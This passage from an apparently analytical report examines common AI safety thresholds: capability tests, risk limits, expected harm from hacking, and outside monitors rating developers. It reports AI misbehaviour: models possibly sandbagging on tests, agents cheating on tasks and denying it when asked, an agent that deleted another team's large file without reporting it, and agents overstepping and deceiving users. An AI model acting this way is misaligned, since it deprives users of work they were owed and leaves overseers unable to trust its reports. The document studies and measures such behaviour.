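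The rule also detects an acceleration only after it has happened. Birch's staff made the new model with the help of older ones, and the new model may speed up their next project even more. Anterola and colleagues consider this delay an advantage, since a company can hardly object to a threshold that it has already passed. The delay is still a flaw in a warning system if progress can become very fast within a few months.

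A higher score also doesn't show what caused the acceleration. A company might have obtained more chips or hired more researchers, and Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to research compute. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on research tasks are also rising unusually fast, and whether the company has used much more compute. They add that rapid progress may justify more safeguards whatever its cause, because the dangers from hacking and weapons would also grow faster. This is a good reason to use speed as a trigger, but a rule that applies whatever the cause is broader than the company policies it is meant to match.

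### How companies have changed their own thresholds

Anthropic published three versions of its policy between February and April 2026. In an earlier version, 2.2, it had listed sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but said the exact threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. It removed the category in version 3.0 without settling either, and had not replaced it by July, when Anterola and colleagues published their comparison.

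Anthropic has also changed how it judges automated research. Up to version 3.0, it used progress between 2018 and 2024 as the baseline, which an outsider could check against published scores. Version 3.2, from April 2026, compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research. This is closer to what Anthropic wants to know, but nobody can observe that rate, so the comparison depends on an estimate that Anthropic is best placed to make.

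Version 3.2 also no longer specifies in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has said that many models already cross the higher threshold if it is read literally, and that it will probably revise the wording.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, which Anterola and colleagues examined, has a second cyber level called "Critical". A model reaches it if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. In July, Anterola and colleagues thought a common rule at this level was not achievable because neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had an equivalent level.

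*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the highest level, when it launched the model in November 2026. Even the highest level therefore triggered safeguards but did not prevent release. For the Astra generation, OpenAI reports stronger monitoring of high-risk users and better resistance to people who try to trick the model into helping with attacks. In its tests of such attempts, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but about one attempt in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, and there is no common standard for how many are too many.

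These revisions create a problem for any common minimum that follows the companies' wording. If the minimum changed whenever a policy did, the least demanding company could lower it for everyone by publishing a new version. Negotiators would have to copy the wording on a fixed date, much as Nardo fixed the starting point for the compute ceiling.

### How quickly models overtake a fixed test

A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish them. This has happened to AISI's collection of short cyber tasks. AISI uses these tasks to estimate the longest task a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

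The longest task in the collection takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. AISI limited both models to 2.5 million tokens, a cap it keeps low so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a task length. A low cap therefore keeps the test useful for longer, but the results understate what a model could do for someone willing to pay for more tokens. That may be acceptable when researchers want a trend line, but it is dangerous when the results are meant to trigger safety measures.

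AISI also built harder simulated networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI made it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Henry de Zoete, who heads AISI, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

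Only eight months had passed since a model first completed The Last Ones. In July, Anterola and colleagues had described unaided attacks on well-defended networks as a future capability level, and by December two models had carried out such attacks in a simulation. If a regulator had chosen Zero Energy as the next common trigger, both Astra models would have crossed it the first time they were tested.

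The test does not show how the models would fare against a real company's defences. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is appropriate for a capability trigger because it should measure what a model could do if someone got around them. The lack of a security team and the head start make the result weaker evidence of real-world danger, although the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol still shows a large jump in ability.

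Zero Energy also gave no intermediate results, since one generation always failed and the next always succeeded. Tests with several difficulty levels can show more. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, compares the same two generations on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14 to 63 percent on the easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite", so the test can still measure further progress.

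Evaluators can also renew a test by replacing its questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on the ExploitBench benchmark but only 39 percent on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. If a common rule had set the trigger at 50 percent, the model would have crossed it on the old version but not on the new one. Whoever renews the test therefore also moves the threshold, as UNEP did when it moved its emissions path. Regulators could avoid this by testing the same models on both versions and adjusting the pass mark, which is roughly what the ECI does when it estimates each benchmark's difficulty.

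Saturation does less harm to a trigger that only requires safeguards. Once a model has completed The Last Ones, its developer must keep protecting it, even after later models pass the test easily. But if every leading model has crossed the trigger, the test can't distinguish which of them need more protection. A common standard therefore needs harder tests in reserve, and AISI's experience suggests that evaluators may take longer to build such a test than models take to pass it.

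A model may also recognise that it is being tested and do worse than it could. Anterola and colleagues raise this as a possible reason why one newer Claude model appeared slightly less helpful than its predecessor in an Anthropic trial, although the trial was small and the difference may have been noise. Completing an attack shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have held back. The same problem affects the speed rule, because a model that holds back on benchmarks makes progress look slower than it is. Before accepting a low score, auditors would need other evidence, such as how the model performs in ordinary work at the company.

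## A common limit on the probability or size of harm

A capability test can show that a model is able to attack a network. The harm that follows also depends on how many people would use the model for attacks, how good its safeguards are and how well the targets defend themselves. A regulator could account for all of this by limiting the risk itself, for instance by allowing each developer at most a one in ten thousand chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such limits for decades, but no government has set one for AI.

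### Acceptable risk in aviation and nuclear power

In American aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) collect these and other examples to ask whether AI could have similar limits.

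When a risk falls between the two British figures, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. An operator may therefore exceed the lower figure if it does this work, but it may not exceed the upper one.

An AI regulator could not simply copy these numbers. Suppose AI had a one in a million chance each year of killing everyone on Earth. Each person's risk of death would be one in a million, at the edge of what British regulators consider broadly acceptable, but the expected toll would be about 8,000 deaths a year. Many regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

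### How engineers show that a machine complies

Testing an aircraft for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate the risk instead. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the nuclear and aerospace industries, and in particular to a reactor safety study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts used fault trees, which start from a disaster and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. They also used event trees, which start from one fault and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails.

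For example, if an aircraft has three independent control systems, each of which fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, which just meets the limit. But if an exploding engine destroys all three systems at once every ten million hours, the risk is about a hundred times too high. The accuracy of the calculation therefore depends on how completely the engineers have listed what can go wrong.

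Engineers can make a good list because they know the machine's parts and the conditions it will operate in, and they can measure how often each part fails. Accident records then provide a check. If a fleet flies 50 million hours a year, a type of failure that occurs once in ten million hours will happen about five times a year, so engineers will soon notice a hundredfold error in the estimated rate.

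AI developers have neither advantage. Jackson and colleagues point out that general-purpose models work in open-ended settings, reach decisions in ways people can't see, and make mistakes that can look like correct answers. Many of the feared disasters also involve attackers, who, unlike a faulty pump, change their methods when a defence works.

### The case for a risk limit in AI

Koessler and colleagues still recommend a risk limit, mainly to help set capability thresholds. Regulators or companies would first choose the acceptable risk. Analysts would then model how a capability could lead to harm and find the capability level at which the risk exceeds that limit.

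Suppose a regulator accepts at most a 1 percent chance a year that criminals use a model to cause $10 billion of damage, and analysts expect 20 groups to try. If the model gives each group a 0.02 percent chance of success, the total risk is 1 − 0.9998^20, or 0.4 percent. If a more capable model gives each group a 0.1 percent chance, the total is 2 percent. The capability threshold should therefore be between the two models. If safeguards keep out 15 of the 20 groups, the more capable model's risk falls to 0.5 percent, so its developer can release it too.

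With a common limit, regulators can measure different dangers in the same unit, and developers can look for the cheapest safeguards that work. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues add that companies setting capability thresholds had mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm, not how likely that harm was, and that this omission can make thresholds too strict. But they consider present risk estimates too unreliable to base release decisions on. For now, they would rely mainly on capability thresholds and treat the risk limit as one consideration among several.

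The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, called for common thresholds before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Its *AI risk thresholds* recommends that governments start with qualitative thresholds and turn them into numbers where possible. It cites radiology and food safety, where regulators have set interim thresholds by expert consensus when data were scarce. However, the interim thresholds it suggests for AI are capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself, combined with a ceiling on training compute. Governments could adopt these without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable.

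The physicist Max Tegmark wants developers to calculate the "Compton constant", his term for the probability that people would lose control of an extremely powerful AI. The name refers to Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. According to a 1959 interview with him, the project would have stopped if the chance of a bomb destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Tegmark's constant is an estimate, so it can serve as a test only if someone also sets a limit for it, as Compton did for the bomb. In 2025 Tegmark put the constant at about 90 percent for a highly advanced AI, 300,000 times Compton's limit.

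### Expected harm from hacking

Anterola and colleagues attempt a full calculation for cyberattacks, using expected harm:

expected harm = attempts a year × chance of success × damage per success

They estimate how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public service.

| Kind of attack | Extra attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Extra harm a year |
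|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords and accounts | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malicious software | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.3 billion |
| Ransomware, large firms | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft from large firms | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
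| Four more advanced kinds | About 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.2 billion |

The total is $67.9 billion a year, 68 times the $1 billion that Anterola and colleagues use as a reference.

Most of the inputs are the authors' own assumptions, as they stress. They started from a published estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose attempts, success rates and losses for ten kinds of attack so that the harm without AI would add up to $500 billion. They also chose how many attempts AI would add. Across the confidence interval for the cost of cybercrime, the extra harm from AI would range from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion.

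The 60 percent success rate comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 runs. But the simulated network was undefended. When the authors multiply estimates for each stage of an attack, they get 8.4 percent, and they do not resolve the sevenfold difference. Using the lower figure would reduce the total only to about $52 billion. Even for a model that never completes the simulated attack, they calculate $49.9 billion, because they keep the same estimates for simpler crimes. The total therefore depends little on the capability that their proposed trigger measures.

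The calculation also leaves out the benefits of AI for defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix flaws. If defensive AI cancelled all the extra harm in the first four rows of the table, about $18 billion would remain.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that the harm from public access would exceed the $1 billion reference across the whole range for the cost of cybercrime. This also holds if we change either of the other two assumptions alone. But if we combine the lowest cost of cybercrime, full defence against the simpler attacks and the 8.4 percent success rate, the total falls to about $0.55 billion. The total could also be too low, because AI working by itself might launch far more attacks than Anterola and colleagues assume, and because the table counts only extra attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the 80 million existing attempts to steal passwords from 10 to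 12 percent, that alone would add $16 billion.

### A yearly total and a single disaster

The $1 billion reference comes from SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, which concerns a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total. Anterola and colleagues compare the two because their formula gives a yearly figure and the legal threshold is a familiar reference for size. They say that exceeding the reference does not mean that any one attack would meet the legal definition. Nearly three-quarters of the total comes from the simpler crimes, including 1.9 million extra account thefts at $10,000 each.

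A test closer to the law would measure how often AI would cause an attack costing more than $1 billion. In the model, only disruption of critical infrastructure and attacks that compromise systems across a whole country cost that much on average. The model's figures imply 0.0026 extra successful attacks a year for the two kinds together, or about one every 380 years. That is 26 times a limit of one in ten thousand a year. The frequency under the model's assumptions would be higher, because some attacks on software suppliers, which cost $500 million on average, would also exceed $1 billion.

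The choice of measure affects which safeguards look most valuable. A company trying to reduce total yearly harm would concentrate on fraud and stolen passwords, while one trying to avoid a billion-dollar incident would concentrate on a few highly skilled attackers.

Under either measure, a lot depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues estimate $135.8 billion of extra harm a year if anyone can download it, $39.3 billion if a public service filters dangerous requests, and $0.32 billion if only vetted users have access. To get from $67.9 billion to below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access.

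But the estimate for vetted users assumes, without a cited source, that vetting prevents 99.9 percent of the harm from the least skilled criminals. If harmful exposure were a little more than three times the assumed level, the total would be above $1 billion. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing what auditors should measure, such as how often vetting fails, than for deciding whether a model complies.

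### Why there is no figure for biological misuse

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons but do not calculate a total. For hacking, they can compare their assumptions with crime surveys, records of break-ins and tests on simulated networks. Successful, sophisticated biological attacks are almost absent from the modern record. Experts can still carefully estimate how often people would attempt one, how often they would succeed and how many people would die, but nobody can check those estimates against outcomes.

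There is also no good biological equivalent of The Last Ones. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that is still hard for the best models, is accepted by several companies and covers the whole risk. The nearest substitute is Anthropic's trials comparing people working with and without a model, but these are small and outsiders can't repeat them. A 2024 RAND experiment, using models that are now more than two years old, found no statistically significant difference between the attack plans of people with a language model and those of people with only the internet.

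Anterola and colleagues suggest a future trigger based on how much a model multiplies the chance of success, with a doubling as one possible value. But doubling a 1 percent chance adds a percentage point of risk, far more than doubling a one in a million chance. Koessler and colleagues advise stating increases in absolute terms because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. A regulator who followed that advice would need to know the risk without AI, and nobody has that figure.

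### Risk compared with what?

For dangers that already exist, such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase that AI causes, known as marginal risk. Regulators then have to decide whether to measure that increase against a world without AI or one that already contains rival models.

Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack is 1 percent without AI. Alder releases a model that raises it to 3 percent. Birch then releases an equally capable model, which raises it only to 3.2 percent because most attackers can already use Alder's. If each company may add at most 0.5 percentage points to the risk that exists just before its release, only Alder has broken the limit, although either model alone would have raised the risk by the same amount. Alder might also argue that Birch was about to release its model anyway, so its own release added almost nothing. Koessler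 and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Regulators can prevent this by fixing the baseline. OpenAI already does this for biological and chemical risks, where its threshold is based on comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021, even though its wider framework takes rivals' behaviour into account. With a fixed baseline, Birch could not excuse its model by pointing to Alder's. But the comparison becomes more hypothetical every year, since nobody can observe what attackers would do today with only the tools of 2021.

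### Whether estimates are good enough for a limit

In the example at the start, an auditor found that Alder's risk was 0.08 percent, just below its ceiling of 0.1 percent. No auditor can measure AI risk that precisely. If the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten in either direction, Alder's true risk could be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.8 percent.

Experts differ by far more than that. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity below 0.01 percent, while Tegmark puts the chance of losing control at 90 percent. They are answering different questions, since Tegmark assumes that someone has already built an extremely powerful AI. Even so, a regulator looking for an expert estimate would find figures almost four orders of magnitude apart.

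Companies could take advantage of this uncertainty. If a low estimate allows a release, a company has a strong reason to produce one, and a precise percentage can make a guess look like a measurement. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and splitting the estimate into separate events, with a different assessor for each, so that no single assessor can easily steer the result. Regulators could also make their own estimates, but they would need a great deal of expertise.

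Developers also can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which harms count, such as large disasters caused directly by someone's use of the model. Regulators must then decide whether to limit each danger separately or all of them together. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A similar combined limit for AI would let a developer offset a higher risk from hacking with a lower risk from biological weapons.

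A limit doesn't have to be precise, and this is the strongest reply to the charge of false precision. Jackson and colleagues describe a method where assessors put each risk in a broad band and record their assumptions, without calculating an exact probability. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten can still distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 0.01 percent risk. Regulators could therefore set two widely separated figures, as in British nuclear safety, and require developers whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it. This would not help where experts disagree by a factor of thousands, as they do about extinction, but it might work for hacking, where estimates can be checked against records.

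Koessler and colleagues also point out that developers already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model. Without a limit, developers choose that level themselves, usually without stating it.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's Code of Practice sets no maximum probability of harm, but companies that sign it must state in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. They do this with the systemic risk tiers described earlier, which they define by capabilities and may supplement with estimates of risk. They must also leave a safety margin and estimate the probability and severity of harm, in either words or numbers.

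The code follows the usual order of risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that organisations normally set criteria for acceptable risk before they analyse the risk, then reduce the risk until it meets those criteria.

Signatories must also use "state of the art" methods to model risk. Jackson and colleagues object that the code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are. Two companies could therefore calculate different risks for the same model. A common maximum would make their results comparable only if they also used the same method.

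### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports on the risk of catastrophe from its models and lets METR review parts of them. The main claims in its August *Risk Report* (2026) use words such as "low" and "very unlikely". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, known as misalignment, from "very low" to "low". Readers can tell that the risk went up but not whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold.

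Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this rating for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

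Under an agreed limit, these two judgments could lead to opposite verdicts. Anthropic might pass if a regulator asked only for a best guess that the risk was below the limit, but would probably fail if the regulator required strong evidence, as in aviation. Without a limit or a standard of proof, METR can publish its doubts, but Anthropic doesn't have to act on them.

One of Anthropic's arguments shows why the standard of proof matters. Anthropic rates severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment as "very unlikely" because four lines of evidence each make it "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose each line cuts the odds to a third. Together they would cut even odds to 1 to 81 if they were independent, but only to 1 to 3 if they all shared the same flaw. One possible flaw, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic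 believes.

METR has also questioned Anthropic's ratings for automated AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was "very low". In November, after Anthropic had shared extensive non-public data, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR thought, unlike Anthropic, that those models might plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold at which Anthropic's policy calls for more caution.

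## Who measures and rates AI developers in public

METR could question Anthropic's risk ratings because Anthropic gave it internal documents and data. Most outsiders who monitor AI companies have much less information. Some estimate how much computing power a company has, others check whether it published what it promised to, and a few grade its safety practices or test its models. Because no common limit exists, these monitors mostly choose their own criteria for judging companies or rank the companies against each other.

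### What a public monitor has to do

Public monitoring involves five tasks, and each one matters for a different reason.

1. Obtain data. If companies withhold information, a monitor can't tell a careless company from a careful but secretive one. The reviewers behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies, have this problem because companies control what they disclose.
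2. Apply one method to every company. Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, is no use for comparing it with OpenAI.
3. Publish the results and the method. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but did not release it, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report. Outsiders therefore can't check whether officials hold every company to the same test.
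4. Let the company answer. Otherwise factual errors stay in the record, and the company can dismiss the whole rating by pointing to one of them. A right to answer should stop short of a veto, which Anthropic had over METR's review.
5. Repeat the exercise on schedule. According to the Future of Life Institute, Zach Stein-Perlman last updated his two trackers of AI companies, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, in September 2025. Anthropic alone has published several new versions of its safety policy since then.

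Climate Action Tracker does most of this for countries' climate pledges. In AI, the work is split among organisations that look at different things.

### Estimating compute, chips and data centres

Epoch AI estimates quantities, such as how much compute a developer used to train a model. The easiest case is a developer that publishes the model's size and the amount of text it learned from. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (one of the model's adjustable internal numbers) and each token of text. Meta reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens for its Llama 3.1 model, which gives:

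6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Many developers no longer publish these figures. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute in 2023, citing competition and safety. Analysts can instead estimate training compute from the hardware. If a developer trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40 percent of that speed, the total is about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. News reports may reveal the number of chips but not the length of the run or the speed achieved. If the run could have lasted from 60 to 120 days, at 30 to 50 percent of full speed, the total could be from 1.6 to 5.2 × 10^26. That entire range is above California's threshold of 10^26.

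Epoch AI labels its estimates by how far off they might be. It is 90 percent sure that estimates labeled "confident" are within a factor of three of the truth. For "likely" estimates the factor is ten, and for "speculative" ones it is 30. Even with a confident estimate of 2 × 10^26, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 0.7 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26, and nobody could be sure whether the model had crossed the trigger.

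Epoch AI bases its chip sales figures largely on financial reports and analysts' estimates. If a manufacturer earns $30 billion from AI chips and the average price is between $30,000 and $40,000, it has sold between 750,000 and a million of them. For data centres, Epoch AI uses satellite images, building permits and company statements. The cooling equipment helps indicate how much power the chips can draw, because nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat that the building must remove. If the cooling suggests 300 megawatts of computers, and each chip with its share of supporting equipment draws 1.5 kilowatts, the site can hold about 200,000 chips. Any error in the power estimate leads to a proportional error in the chip count.

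A satellite image doesn't show who is renting the chips, or whether the renter is training a model or answering customers. To find that out, analysts would need something like the audited compute disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose.

### Counting and scoring the Seoul frameworks

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul promised to publish their safety frameworks by the summit in France in February 2025. This deadline is almost the only number in the commitments that applies to every signatory, and it makes one part of the promise easy to check. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

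The count does not distinguish vague frameworks from detailed ones. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve for the research organisation SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so a company can see exactly what to dispute.

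Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers calculated what a company would score if it copied the best competitor's practice on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for managing risk | 20% | 75% |
| How the company reduces risk | 21% | 54% |
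| How it identifies risks | 16% | 47% |
| How it analyses risks and sets limits | 17% | 39% |

The best practices average 54 percent, three times the median. Companies can't easily claim that such commitments are impractical when a competitor has already made them. The low figure in the last row is more worrying for anyone who wants a common limit on risk, because it means even the best existing practices fall far short of the criteria. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. Most relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

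Stelling and colleagues say they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is or whether the company acts on it. If Alder and Birch from the earlier example each published a precise ceiling on risk, they could earn the same credit, even though Birch's ceiling is much higher. A score of 34 percent also doesn't mean a company is a third of the way to being safe.

Updates to public ratings matter because companies can lower their scores by revising their frameworks. The researchers found several revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification. SaferAI had updated its public ratings by July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's reviewers draw on SaferAI's evidence but do their own scoring.

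Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. They pledged to assess their models before release. Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication but has not published the results, so outsiders can't judge how well it kept this promise.

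### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades AI companies twice a year. Its July 2026 index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. The index covers topics such as risk assessment, whistleblower protection and "existential safety", which means how well a company has prepared for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Seven outside experts read the evidence and assign grades in the areas they know. The institute averages their grades for each area, then averages the six area grades.

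| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Points in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.33 |

The letter grades exaggerate some differences. OpenAI fell 0.02 points short of keeping its C+, which requires 2.3 points. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. Between the two editions, the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, one on military use and one on companies' responses to serious incidents. These changes may partly explain OpenAI's lower grade.

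Averaging also lets a company offset a weak grade in one area with a strong one in another. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information but only a D+ for existential safety, the best mark in the industry for that category. Someone who cared mainly about extreme risks would therefore read the table very differently from someone who cared about openness.

The reviewers grade companies against absolute standards rather than against each other, so all nine could fail. But each reviewer decides how much weight to give the indicators within an area, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Readers therefore can't trace a grade to the judgement behind it, as they can with SaferAI's scores. Some of the indicators also depend on the institute's own preferences. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed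 a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe. A company with a bad grade can reasonably say that it never agreed to be judged this way.

Still, the index is useful for tracking how promises change. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to being dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Checking each company only against its current commitments would miss these changes, because the check would not include pledges the company had deleted.

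### Gray Swan's tests of AI agents

Gray Swan, a security company, tests how models behave. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, has results from 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that this benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and that the testers repeat each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

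OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8 percent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 62.8 percent. The margins of error are wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5), so small differences in rank mean little, but error could not plausibly explain the gap between Grok and the leading models.

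Google's results show that one model's score can misrepresent the company as a whole. A monitor that rated Google by its best model, Neon, would report a cheating rate of 8 percent, while one that rated it by its worst, Flash, would report 63 percent. If customers used Neon for 90 percent of their tasks and Flash for the rest, the combined rate would be about 13.5 percent.

Results also depend on the tasks. The UK's AISI looked for cheating in its own hacking tests in July 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated and most did not admit it when asked. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives rates of 11.4 to 14.1 percent of tests for the three OpenAI models and 9.1 and 7.8 percent for the two Anthropic models. OpenAI is ahead in Gray Swan's results, however. The two organisations tested different models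 on different tasks, so both results can be right, but neither supports a general claim that one company's models are more honest.

Gray Swan also measures the chance that an attacker can trick a model into helping with chemical weapons in a single attempt. That chance is 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. A low rate per attempt can still mean a high risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who tried 50 times would have about a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once against Astra (1 − 0.986^50) and a 95 percent chance against Neon.

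Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the test and have to trust the company. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Neither fact shows that the results are biased. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, has a written policy on conflicts of interest and publishes its results in detail, as Faisal reports. It also records changes to the tracker and invites people to report errors.

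METR tracks how AI agents behave outside of tests. Its list of *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of those cases involved both overstepping the task and deception. The list shows what agents can do, but not how often they do it, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. A company that reports its incidents would also look worse on such a list than one that hides them.

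### What a shared target would change

These monitors ask different questions, but none of them can use a number that the companies have agreed on.

| Monitor | Question | Standard for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | How much compute does a company have or use? | None, though readers can apply a legal trigger |
| Count of Seoul frameworks | Did the company publish what it promised? | The Seoul deadline |
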